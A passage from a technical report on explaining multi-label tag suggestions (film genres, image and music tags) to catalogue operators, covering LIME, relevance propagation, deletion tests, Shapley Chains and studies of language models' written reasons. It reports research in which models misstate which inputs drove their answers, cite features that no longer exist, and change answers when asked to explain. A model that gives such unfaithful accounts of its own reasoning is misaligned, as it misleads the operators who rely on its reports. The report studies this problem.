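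They also hope that explanations will build trust and lead people to adopt more of the suggested tags. That is a reasonable goal for a platform whose users add too few tags, but a catalogue benefits only if the adopted tags are correct. An operator should hesitate over a wrong suggestion, and an explanation that removes this hesitation makes the catalogue worse. To tell whether the explanations had helped, a study would have to count correct and wrong acceptances separately.

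Film-genre researchers have mostly judged the explanations themselves. In *An interpretable multi-transformer ensemble for text-based movie genre classification*, Shaukat et al. (2025) averaged the scores of three language models to predict genres from plots. They explained the predictions with LIME, which repeatedly changes the words of a plot to estimate how much each word affects a genre's score. For *Glitter* (2001), a film about a young singer, LIME picked out "love", "relationship" and "falling" for romance, and "young", "super" and "stardom" for drama.

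The words for romance look right. "Super" is an odd reason to call a film a drama, but Shaukat et al. list it as a key contributor without comment. An operator might wonder whether the model was relying on an accident of wording. Both genres fit the film, so neither example shows what an operator would see next to a wrong suggestion. Shaukat et al. write that LIME made the model more trustworthy, but they didn't ask any users, and they acknowledge that the altered texts LIME uses can make it less reliable in complex multi-label tasks.

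*Multi-Label Movie Genre Classification with Attention Mechanism on Movie Plots* (Shaukat, Ejaz and colleagues, 2025) presents even less evidence, illustrating its model's explanations with a single film. In that film, *Committed* (2000), a woman follows her husband across the country after he leaves her. The explanation consists of attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the plot. The researchers matched highly weighted phrases to genres, such as "husband leaves her" to romance and "complications arise" to drama. These matches are plausible, but a person who already knows the predicted genres can find a plausible match for many phrases.

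### How accurate is film tagging now?

The model with attention weights reached a micro-averaged precision of 83.6% on Trailers12K, a collection of 12,000 films with ten genres. The model explained with LIME reached 80.1%. But precision doesn't count missed tags. For fantasy films, the LIME paper reports a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.44, so most of the model's fantasy tags were right, but it missed more than half of the fantasy films. Averaging the paper's F1 scores for the ten genres gives a macro-F1 of 0.69.

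In both papers, the average precision per genre and the average precision per film are identical to two decimal places for each of the two models on every collection. These averages measure different things and would rarely match even once, so one of them is probably wrong because of a calculation or copying error.

General-purpose language models now do better, even without training on the particular collection. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) gave nine of them the complete subtitles of films and asked for one to four genres from a list of 22. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a micro-F1 of 0.849 and a macro-F1 of 0.833, averaged over subtitles in six languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, scored 0.816 and 0.805.

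Even Gemini got the complete set of genres right for only 40.8% of films. An operator who agreed with the reference genres, which come from IMDb, would have to add or remove at least one genre for about six films in ten.

Results also varied widely by genre. The published percentages imply that the genre test used 200 films, so the table below converts those percentages into numbers of films. The F1 scores combine all six subtitle languages.

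| Genre | Films | F1, Gemini 3.8 Flash | F1, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 100 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Comedy | 76 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mystery | 33 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Biography | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Musical | 13 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| History | 11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The scores for sport depend on four films, so they are weak evidence about either model. The result for biography is more informative. Qwen3, another model with downloadable weights, missed the genre in 111 of 114 cases (19 films in six languages) but never suggested it wrongly. An operator reviewing Qwen3's three "biography" suggestions would have found them all correct, and explanations for them wouldn't have revealed the 111 misses.

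Gemini's F1 for animation was 0.92, which is surprisingly high for a model that had only the dialogue. It may have relied on the way characters talk in family films, which often goes with animation but isn't what the tag means. Or it may have identified the film and drawn on its training data for the genres, although the prompt told the models not to use outside knowledge. In either case, the suggestion would usually be correct, and the operator would have no reason to question it. Nayeem and colleagues didn't ask the models to explain their genre choices, so the results don't show which happened.

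A separate task on offensive language did require evidence. The models had to list the line number of every subtitle that contained it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.996 for lines with strong profanity and 0.397 for mild obscenity, which is much harder to define. An operator can check a cited line in seconds. If the line contains offensive language, the tag is justified, whatever led the model to suggest it.

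In *Demystifying ChatGPT* (2025), researchers added a written description of each film's poster to the subtitles they gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. This improved predictions for genres including action, horror and western, but worsened them for others. The researchers suggest that action and horror posters are easier to recognise because of their intense colours and dynamic images.

These results are for genres, which are easier to predict than many of the 85 tags on the Italian list. A model that recognises dramas reliably may still be poor at recognising "parenthood" or "small town", so the high scores of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence about how many suggestions for rare tags an operator would have to reject. *Movie Tag Prediction Using Multi-label Classification with BERT* (2025) describes a model trained on the larger and more detailed MovieLens Tag Genome, using plots, reviews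 and subtitles, but the abstract gives no scores.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A conversational model can also explain its own suggestions in words, which would be easier to add to a tagging tool than LIME. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether such explanations are true. Ten models that accept both text and images assigned genres to 300 films from a plot summary, a poster or both, and predicted which genres they would have chosen with different inputs. The researchers then ran the models on those inputs and compared the results with the predictions, so no person had to judge whether an explanation sounded convincing.

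The models greatly underestimated how much a missing input mattered. When the researchers supplied it, the genres changed for a median of 70.1% of films, but the models' median prediction was below 10%. This measure is strict, because adding or dropping one genre counts as a change, but the models applied the same standard when they predicted their own answers.

The models also misidentified which inputs they had used when they had both the plot and the poster. For 48.8% of films, their explanations were that the plot alone would have led to the same genres and the poster alone would not, but this was true for only 25.5%. Both inputs were necessary for 38% of films, but the explanations reflected this for only 14.3%. If a tagging tool tells an operator that it suggested "mystery" because of the plot, that explanation isn't reliable without a check. The tool can check it by removing the poster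 and running the model again.

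## How is the explanation for one tag computed?

Removing the poster and running the model again shows how much the poster as a whole mattered. The same test works on smaller parts of the input, such as single words. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method that picked out "love" and "stardom" for *Glitter*, runs thousands of these tests and condenses the results into one number per word. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs only the model's inputs and scores, so it can be used on a model that a catalogue's owner rents from another company.

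### LIME step by step

To explain the tag "serial killer" for one film, LIME does the following:

1. It splits the plot into parts that it can remove, in this case words.
2. It makes altered copies of the plot, each with a random selection of words missing.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for "serial killer".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original plot.
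5. It fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, using only a few words.
6. It shows the operator the linear model's weights, for example by colouring the words.

A positive weight means that the word raised the score for the tag, and a negative weight means that it lowered it. In symbols, the explanation $\xi(x)$ for a plot $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\Bigl[\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

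- $z$ is an altered copy of the plot, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each word still present and 0 for each missing word.
- $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the tag on that copy.
- $g$ is the simple model that stands in for the classifier, and $G$ is the family it comes from. Here $g(z')=w_0+\sum_i w_i z'_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$ and $w_0$ is a constant. (The original paper leaves out the constant.)
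- $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the closeness of the copy to the original. $D$ is a distance between the two, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the closeness falls as the distance grows.
- $\mathcal L$ is the total squared error of the simple model, with close copies counting for more.
- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. For text it is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more.

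LIME chooses the $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to exactly zero, because checking every possible set of $K$ words would take too long. It then fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares, counting copies closer to the original more heavily.

"Local" in the name means that the weights describe how the classifier behaves on this plot and on altered copies of it, so a word with a large weight here may have no weight in another film's plot.

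In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a laptop to explain a prediction by a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. This took under three seconds with 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Computers are faster now, and a tagging tool can also prepare explanations before the operator opens the item.

### What should an operator make of "Venice"?

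Here is an invented plot: "In Venice, a detective hunts a killer who leaves a mask on each victim." The model suggests "serial killer" with a score of 0.82. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose LIME can remove only "killer" and "Venice", which gives four versions of the plot.

| Version of the plot | Model's score | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.82 | 0.8025 |
| Without "Venice" | 0.55 | 0.5675 |
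| Without "killer" | 0.30 | 0.3175 |
| Without either | 0.10 | 0.0825 |

If all four versions count equally, a word's weight is the average amount by which the score falls when that word goes, once with the other word present and once with it missing:

$$w_{\text{killer}}=\frac{(0.82-0.30)+(0.55-0.10)}{2}=0.485,$$

$$w_{\text{Venice}}=\frac{(0.82-0.55)+(0.30-0.10)}{2}=0.235.$$

The constant is 0.0825, and the estimates are never off by more than 0.0175, so the linear model is a good summary of these four scores. Weighting the versions by closeness to the original changes the model slightly. If the versions missing one word count half as much as the original, and the version missing both counts a tenth as much, the weights become 0.51 and 0.26.

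The operator should save the tag, because the plot describes a killer with several victims. But the city has almost half the weight of "killer", even though a city is not part of the meaning of "serial killer". This is a reason to question the model.

Whether "Venice" changed the suggestion for this film depends on the threshold. Without "Venice", the score is 0.55, so the model would still have suggested the tag at a threshold of 0.50, but not at 0.60.

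LIME doesn't show why "Venice" affects the score. It may be a coincidence in the training data. If the model learned the tag from 15 films and three were set in Venice, as *Don't Look Now* (1973) is, it may have learned to associate the tag with the city. Another possibility is that the model reacts to the gap in the sentence, or to the loss of any city at all. Someone can test this by replacing "Venice" with "Leeds". If the score returns to about 0.82, it doesn't depend on which city is named. If it stays near 0.55, Venice itself is probably raising the score, and the next step is to look at how the model tags other films set there, because the weight of 0.235 applies only to this plot.

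The word "killer" has the most influence on the model's prediction, but it would fit a film with a single murder equally well. The words "each victim" justify "serial". An operator who read only the highlighted words could take "killer" as excellent evidence for the tag and miss this difference.

### When words work together

A linear model gives each word a fixed value, but many classifiers respond to combinations. Suppose a model scores a plot 0.80 if it contains both "serial" and "killer", and 0.10 if either is missing. Keeping or removing each word gives four versions of the plot, and if all four count equally, LIME gives each word a weight of 0.35. Suppose the model scores another plot 0.80 if it contains either "killer" or "murderer", and 0.10 if both are missing. LIME again gives each word a weight of 0.35.

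The operator would see the same colours in both cases, although removing one word ruins the first suggestion and has no effect on the second. Weighting by closeness helps to separate the two cases. With the same weights as in the Venice example, each word gets 0.56 in the first plot and 0.14 in the second. The result therefore depends on $\sigma$, a setting that an operator would probably never see.

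Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the item. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the "serial" and "killer" example, the equally weighted linear model estimates 0.625 for the full plot when the true score is 0.80, so a tool could warn the operator that the highlights are a poor summary.

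### What can LIME remove from an image?

Removing single pixels would hardly change an image, so LIME first divides it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It removes a patch by painting it grey. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the operator sees the patches with the highest weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photo of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a score of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. For "electric guitar", LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They argue that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier because it shows that the mistake is reasonable. They may be right about the classifier, but the operator still has to reject "electric guitar".

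Some tags don't belong to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photos "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the brown tint is everywhere. Painting patches grey can also add evidence for a tag. For a tag such as "black and white", greying patches of a colour photo might raise the score. LIME would then report that the colours had counted against the tag, which is true but gives little guidance on where to look.

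### Instruments as removable parts

Music is harder to cut up because sounds overlap. Earlier versions of LIME for music removed rectangles from a spectrogram, a picture of a recording with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A rectangle may contain bits of the singing, guitar and drums, and what remains after removing it may no longer sound like music.

*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses software to separate a recording into its sources, such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. It makes an altered copy by mixing some of the sources back together and leaving out the others. It can also cut the recording into time segments, so that one removable part might be the drums in a particular few seconds. The operator can listen to the explanation. For a song that a tagger had labelled "female vocalist", the three most important parts were vocals by a female singer. For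 a "rock" song, the most important parts contained driving drums and a distorted guitar.

*MusicLIME* (2024), a method for models that take both sound and lyrics, divided each recording into 10 time segments and each segment into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, giving 40 parts in addition to the words of the lyrics. An operator checking "melancholic" could see whether the tag came mostly from the words or from the sound.

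These explanations can't be more specific than the parts they refer to. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) explains the tag "hip-hop" for 478 three-second snippets from six songs. Vocals contributed most to a high score, more than bass or drums. But audioLIME couldn't identify what about the vocals mattered, whether rapping, rhythm or something about the recording. "Vocals" is also a plausible reason for many other tags, so an operator would learn little from it alone.

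### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Yang and Lin used for video tags, doesn't alter the input. It starts with the tag's score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer until it reaches the words or pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

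$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has received from the layer above. $z_{ij}$ is how much neuron $i$, one layer below, contributes to activating neuron $j$. It is usually the activation of neuron $i$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to neuron $j$. The sum over $k$ covers all the neurons that feed into $j$. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that activated it, in proportion to their contributions.

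No relevance appears or disappears on the way, so the relevances $R_p$ of all parts $p$ of the input add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

This is the conservation rule. Suppose a small network gives "serial killer" a raw score of 1.5, which the sigmoid function converts to 0.82. Neuron A contributed 1.2 of the raw score and neuron B contributed 0.3. "Killer" supplied three-quarters of A's input and a third of B's, and "Venice" supplied the rest. Then

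$$R_{\text{killer}}=\tfrac34(1.2)+\tfrac13(0.3)=1.0,\qquad R_{\text{Venice}}=\tfrac14(1.2)+\tfrac23(0.3)=0.5,$$

and the two add up to 1.5. These numbers aren't comparable with LIME's weights, because they are shares of the raw score, while LIME's weights are changes in the final score.

A tool can add up relevances over any region. In an image network, each pixel has a relevance, and the relevance of a horse is the sum over its pixels. Likewise, a language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and the sum of their relevances is the relevance of the word.

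Relevance values can add up, as conservation requires, and still be wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues list several versions of the rule. One of them, the "flat" rule, satisfies conservation perfectly but divides each neuron's relevance equally among all the neurons below it, whatever they contributed. They used it only in the lowest layers, and an operator would learn almost nothing about the model from a heatmap made with it throughout. Another version counts only positive contributions, so its heatmap can't show evidence against a tag. A third adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, which loses a little relevance. Two tools that use LRP can therefore show different heatmaps for the same tag, photo and network.

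LRP takes much less computation than LIME because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network instead of thousands of runs. But it needs access to the inside of the network, so a site that sends its images to a commercial service, as Wikimedia Commons did, can't use LRP unless the service provides it.

### Testing an explanation by deletion

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on. A person can't judge this by looking at the explanation, because a heatmap that highlights the horse looks sensible for the tag "horse" even if the model used something else.

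The usual test is to delete the highlighted parts and run the model again. If $H$ is the set of highlighted parts, the test measures

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ without }H).$$

In the Venice example, deleting "killer" lowers the score by 0.52 and deleting "Venice" lowers it by 0.27. A fair test also deletes the same number of parts at random, since deleting almost any part might lower the score a little.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used deletion to check a surprising heatmap. For some horse photos, LRP indicated that an image classifier was relying on text in the corner crediting the photo's source. When they cut the text out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly. The score hardly changed for a second model, whose heatmap had highlighted the horse and rider.

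The test also works in reverse, by keeping only the highlighted parts. Haunschmid and colleagues did this with two music taggers and 100 songs, 20 for each of five common tags. They gave the tagger only the top few parts of each explanation and checked whether its top tag stayed the same. The tag stayed the same more often with audioLIME's top parts than with the top spectrogram rectangles or with parts chosen at random from those audioLIME had weighted positively.

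Deletion also has weaknesses. If a plot contains both "killer" and "murderer" and either word is enough for the tag, deleting one changes nothing, even though the model uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that an explanation method that removed one word at a time did poorly on decision trees for a similar reason. A plot with missing words is also unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the text is odd. LIME already computes its weights from deletions, so testing it with more deletions of the same kind mainly checks whether the linear model summarised their effects well.

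Testing an explanation method is more convincing when the model's reasons are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could use at most ten words from any book or DVD review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words. LIME may do worse on large neural networks because they are far more complicated, and nobody has a list of their true reasons to check its explanations against.

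Haunschmid and colleagues deliberately gave classifiers a fault by training them to distinguish guitar from piano on clips in which drums always accompanied guitars and never pianos. Accuracy was 99.9% on new clips that followed this pattern, but it fell to 12.6% when drums accompanied the pianos instead, far below the 50% expected from guessing. For clips that the classifiers labeled "guitar" in this second test, audioLIME ranked drums as the most important part more than 99% of the time.

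They also applied audioLIME to ten untrained networks with random settings. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a consistent, sensible explanation of its output would have to come from the explanation method. Some methods for images are known to fail this test, because they outline the edges of objects almost regardless of the model. audioLIME passed, because the instruments it selected for the untrained networks followed no pattern.

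### Why the highlights can change between runs

If an operator opens the same film twice, LIME may highlight different words, even though the model has not changed. A plot with 71 different words has $2^{71}$ possible altered copies, or about $2.4\times10^{21}$. LIME tries a few thousand chosen at random, and a different selection gives slightly different weights.

The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of copies. If each word is missing from about half of the $N$ copies and the linear model's typical error is $s$, the random error in a word's weight is roughly $2s/\sqrt N$. With $s=0.15$, that is 0.03 for 100 copies and 0.004 for 5,000. A word with a weight of 0.485 stays on top either way. Words with weights of 0.02 and 0.01 will often swap places with 100 copies, and one of them may drop off a list of the top ten. (Weighting by closeness makes the error larger than this, because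 distant copies hardly count.)

Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this sampling noise, but Haunschmid and colleagues call the noise one of LIME's main issues. They avoided it by dividing each song into four to six instruments, which gives only 16 to 64 versions, few enough to try them all. Their earlier study used about 300 parts per recording and needed 50,000 altered copies for each explanation. *MusicLIME* gives more detailed explanations by using 40 sound parts, but these have about a trillion combinations, so it has to sample them.

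A tool can hide the problem by using the same random numbers every time. Both visits to the film would then show the same highlights, but the highlights would be no more accurate. A slower but more honest approach is to run LIME several times and highlight only the words that keep coming up. LRP doesn't have this problem, because it involves no random choices once someone has picked a rule.

### Reasons in words

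A written reason from a language model, such as "the plot follows a detective hunting a murderer", is easier to read than a heatmap and can describe things a highlighted patch can't show, such as the order of events. But the reason is just more text generated by the same model, with no guarantee that it matches what led the model to suggest the tag. Whether such reasons are true is also a separate question from whether they improve an operator's decisions.

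The film experiment in which models misjudged how far they relied on plots and posters also gives reason for caution about relying on a model's doubts. Javadov and colleagues asked models that had only the plot or only the poster whether it was enough to settle the genres. In the median case, a model judged 11.6% of inputs insufficient. Adding the missing plot or poster then changed the genres 77.6% of the time, but it changed them for about 70% of all inputs, so doubts raised at random would have been nearly as reliable. The models had also raised doubts about only 13.9% of the inputs whose genres changed.

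A model may also suggest a tag because it recognises the film, not because of anything in the plot or poster. It may then cite a line of the plot that it didn't need. When eight of the ten models were given only a film's title, they reached between 60% and 93% of the scores they got with the plot and poster.

Asking a model to explain its tags can change them. Given both plot and poster, the eight models produced a different set of genres for a median of 55.5% of inputs when the prompt also asked for an explanation. A tool that requests tags and reasons separately may therefore show reasons for tags other than the ones it displays.

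*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also tested written reasons, by removing an object from about 3,400 images and asking eight models questions about the images before and after. There were about 5,300 test cases because some images came with more than one question or statement. If the reasons are faithful, they should mention the object more often when removing it has a large effect on the answer. The researchers measured this with a correlation, which is 0 if mentions are unrelated to the effect.

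| When the model writes its reason | General questions about images | Whether a statement fits an image |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Before answering | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four averages are low. The difference between the rows is surprising, because a reason given before the answer can influence it, while one given afterwards can only justify it. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) makes the same distinction. The rows may differ because a model reasoning step by step lists many objects whether or not they matter, which would weaken the correlation.

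The editing software also caused some of the measured effect, though not all of it. For one model, the researchers had the software redraw 500 images without removing anything. When the model answered before reasoning, this changed its answer for 3.6% of the images, compared with 9.4% when an object was removed. When it reasoned before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%.

Another test edits the feature that the model cites in its explanation. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, applied this test to 120 questions about images and found substantial gaps in faithfulness. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, expanded it to 300 questions. In one example, a model cited the strings as its reason for identifying a racket. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface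 like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

A model can pass without changing its answer. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still answer "car" when the headlights are edited out, but it should stop mentioning them. Models passed only if both the new answer and the new reason fitted the edited image. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better. A model can also fail because it misread the edited image, rather than because its first reason was false.

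*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence on the other side. It tested how well one language model could predict another's behaviour, with and without the second model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Written reasons therefore contain information about how a model decides. But explanations that improve predictions on average can still be wrong about the film the operator is checking.

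A written reason may also be more useful for checking the item than for checking the model. Javadov and colleagues included 55 driving questions for which annotators had marked the camera view that contained the answer. They split each scene's six views into two groups. When a model's explanation attributed the answer to only one group, that group contained the marked view 97.3% of the time. The test was small and used a different task, but it suggests that an operator could use a reason to find the relevant scene or sentence, even if the model would have suggested the same tag without it.

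A tool can check whether the model needed the sentence it cited by deleting that sentence and running the model again. It should repeat the test because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, the same model can give different answers and different reasons for the same input. If the "serial killer" tag disappears whenever the sentence is deleted, the reason is probably sound. If the tag remains, the reason may be false, or the plot may also mention the murders elsewhere.

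## What changes when one item carries many tags?

Deleting a sentence and running the model again tests the reason for a single tag, but most films get several. Systems usually treat each tag as its own yes-or-no question and explain each answer separately. An operator would get five sets of coloured words for the five tags that the network suggested for *The Matrix*. Systems that write explanations tend to work the same way. *WeNLEX* (2026), for example, describes a chest X-ray system that writes one explanation for each condition a classifier predicts.

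### One batch of altered copies serves every tag

Explaining 85 tags doesn't take 85 times as much computing as explaining one. A multi-label classifier scores all its tags every time it runs, so LIME can run it once on each altered copy of the plot and keep the whole row of scores. According to LIME's documentation, the scores form a table with one column per tag, and the software fits a separate linear model to each column. With the default of 5,000 copies for a text, 85 tags need 5,000 runs instead of 425,000. (Relevance propagation saves less, because it needs a separate backward pass for each tag.)

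When an item carries many tags, the operator has much less attention to give each explanation. LIME lists ten words per tag by default, so five tags can produce 50 highlights, and the plots in the Italian film collection average only 71 words. It would be better to colour only the words for the tag the operator clicks on.

Someone also has to choose which tags to explain. LIME has an option to explain only the tags with the highest scores, but this works badly when each tag has its own threshold. In the invented scores for *The Matrix* near the start of this report, "violence" had the fourth-highest score but missed its threshold, while "thought-provoking" came sixth and cleared its own. A tool that explained the top five would give the operator a reason for "violence", which wasn't suggested, but no reason for "thought-provoking", which was.

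Some methods also give nearly the same explanation for every tag. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) compares methods that explain image tags in words, using photos that can contain several objects. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, described whatever dominated the photo, whichever tag it was explaining. For one photo, its explanation of the tag "person" mentioned the shape of a sedan. An operator who saw the same explanation next to "car" and "person" would have good reason to ignore it for "person".

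### What separate explanations leave out

Suppose a plot says that a trader "makes a killing" on the stock market, and the model suggests "murder", "crime" and "violence". All three tags are wrong because the model misread one word, but they seem to support each other. An operator who opens the explanations one by one might not notice the shared error. A table with words as rows and tags as columns would make it obvious, because the row for "killing" would have a large number in every column.

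*LIPEx* (2023) describes a method that produces this kind of table. In one example, the top five words for the most likely class were "feel", "valued", "joy", "treasures" and "incredibly", and the second class had a distinctly different set. Different words would be expected there, because each text gets only one class. An item can have several tags, so the same word can be good evidence for two of them.

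A model can also use one tag as evidence for another. *HyperLabel* (2026) describes a classifier that learns which labels go together. On a Reuters news sample, it linked "soy-oil", "rapeseed", "palm-oil" and "vegoil", which often appear in the same market reports. A film tagger could similarly raise the score for "horror" because "zombies" is likely. If the operator then rejects "zombies", there is less reason to apply "horror", but a list of highlighted words for "horror" wouldn't show that connection.

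Dependence between tags matters less for rare tags if media resemble the collection in *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026), whose labels are types of programming error. A few frequent pairs of labels accounted for most of the dependence, and the rarest labels were close to independent. Letting the labels interact inside the model improved its ranking of them but didn't raise F1. Film tags may behave differently, since a rare tag such as "zombies" nearly always appears with a common one.

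### Tags that the model should have suggested

An explanation beside each suggested tag can't help with a tag the model didn't suggest. Models miss tags partly because their training data often lack correct ones, and developers usually treat a missing tag as a "no". Missing tags were the most common fault in Flickr users' tagging.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification*, studied how treating missing labels as absent during training affects a model. They trained two copies of an image network on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, one with all the labels and the other with only some. They then compared the two networks' heatmaps for labels that were truly present. Both highlighted similar regions, but the second network's values there were much lower. In these networks, a label's raw score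 is the average of its heatmap, so the second network scored correct labels too low.

Let $p$ be the model's current score for a tag that belongs on the photo, computed from a raw score. If the data include the tag, training pushes the raw score up with a strength of $1-p$. If the tag is missing, training pushes it down with a strength of $p$. Leaving out the tag therefore changes the push by 1, however confident the model already was.

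Kim and colleagues' remedy is to multiply every positive value in the heatmap by a constant $\alpha$ and leave the negative values unchanged. In an invented example, a photo has four regions, whose values for "dog" are 2, 0, −1 and −3. Their average is −0.5, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.38. With $\alpha=3$, the 2 becomes 6, the average rises to 0.5 and the score rises to 0.62, so the tag would clear a threshold of 0.5. The score for "cat", whose values are 0, −1, −1 and −2, stays the same because none of them is positive. The remedy improved performance by a large margin on three image collections in which each training photo had only one recorded label. All the labels were for visible things, so the result may not carry over to tags such as "suspenseful".

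This suggests that operators should look at tags that fell just short of their thresholds. If the heatmap for a low-scoring "dog" tag highlights a dog, the operator should probably add the tag. But the tool shouldn't rescale each heatmap to its own maximum, because that makes weak evidence look as strong as clear evidence.

Words that no suggested tag relies on could also help a person find missing tags. If the plot contains "robs a bank" and the phrase has almost no weight for any tag on the list, the model may have missed "bank robbery". A tool could underline such phrases with little extra computation, since it has already computed the weights. But most words in a plot don't need a tag, so many of the underlined phrases wouldn't indicate a missing one.

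### Shapley Chains

Some models use a classifier chain, in which the first classifier predicts one tag from the item and each later classifier predicts another tag from the item and the earlier predictions. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to trace a later tag back through the earlier ones.

The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among its contributors. A word's Shapley value is the average amount the score rises when that word is added, if the words are added to an empty plot one at a time in every possible order. For the invented Venice plot in the previous section, the values are 0.485 for "killer" and 0.235 for "Venice". They match LIME's equally weighted results because there were only two words, and they add up to 0.72, the full rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.82.

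In a chain, an earlier tag gets a Shapley value as well, as if it were another word. Ayad and colleagues call a word's own value its direct contribution. They then divide the earlier tag's value among the words that produced that tag, and call each word's share its indirect contribution. For word $i$ and tag $j$,

$$\text{indirect}_j(i)=\sum_{k<j}\phi_j(k)\,Z_k(i),$$

where $\phi_j(k)$ is the Shapley value of earlier tag $k$ for tag $j$, and $Z_k(i)$ is the share of tag $k$ that traces back to word $i$. For the first tag in the chain, that share is the size of the word's Shapley value divided by the total for all words.

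In another invented example, a chain predicts "crime" first and then "suspenseful", and "crime" has a Shapley value of 0.20 for "suspenseful".

| Word | Value for "crime" | Share of "crime" | Direct, for "suspenseful" | Indirect, through "crime" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robbery | 0.30 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| detective | 0.20 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| midnight | 0.00 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

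If a tool showed only the direct column, the operator would conclude that "robbery" had nothing to do with "suspenseful". In a medical example from Ayad and colleagues, a chain predicts obesity first and then uses that prediction to predict psoriasis, a skin disease. Diet and exercise affect the psoriasis prediction only through obesity, so an explanation of the psoriasis prediction alone leaves them out, and a patient might think that only genes and environment matter.

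Ayad and colleagues mainly tested Shapley Chains on an artificial task, predicting whether exactly one of two inputs is on ("xor"). They used logistic regression, a simple model that can't learn this pattern from the two inputs alone but can if the chain first predicts whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. Shapley Chains gave both inputs an indirect contribution. When they applied SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, to separate classifiers, it gave both inputs zero.

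But that zero is correct, because a separate classifier that can't learn the pattern ignores both inputs. The test therefore compares explanations of two different models. A fairer comparison would apply ordinary Shapley values to the whole chain, letting the earlier predictions change whenever an input does. If the chain always gets "xor" right and the four combinations of inputs are equally common, each input gets 0.25 when exactly one of them is on. That number already includes the indirect influence. Shapley Chains also shows which earlier predictions that influence passed through, which is still useful because an operator who has just rejected "crime" should know that "suspenseful" partly depended on it.

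How the inputs contribute to a tag also depends on the order in which the chain predicts the tags, which an engineer chose. Ayad and colleagues tried all six orders of the three tags in the artificial task. The inputs contributed only indirectly to "xor" when the chain predicted it last, both directly and indirectly when it came second, and not at all when it came first. Averaging over all orders is possible for three tags but impractical for 85, which have more than $10^{128}$ orders.

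Ayad and colleagues also tried the method on census data, predicting a person's sex, occupation and income. Weekly working hours contributed more to the occupation prediction indirectly, through the predicted sex, than directly. They judged for themselves which explanations made more sense and didn't test the method on users. The simpler version of their formula also ignores signs when dividing up an earlier tag's contribution, so a word that counted against "crime" still gets a positive share.

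A later theorem supports keeping the explanations separate. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, started from the four rules that define Shapley values:

- The contributions add up to the total.
- Features with identical effects get equal contributions.
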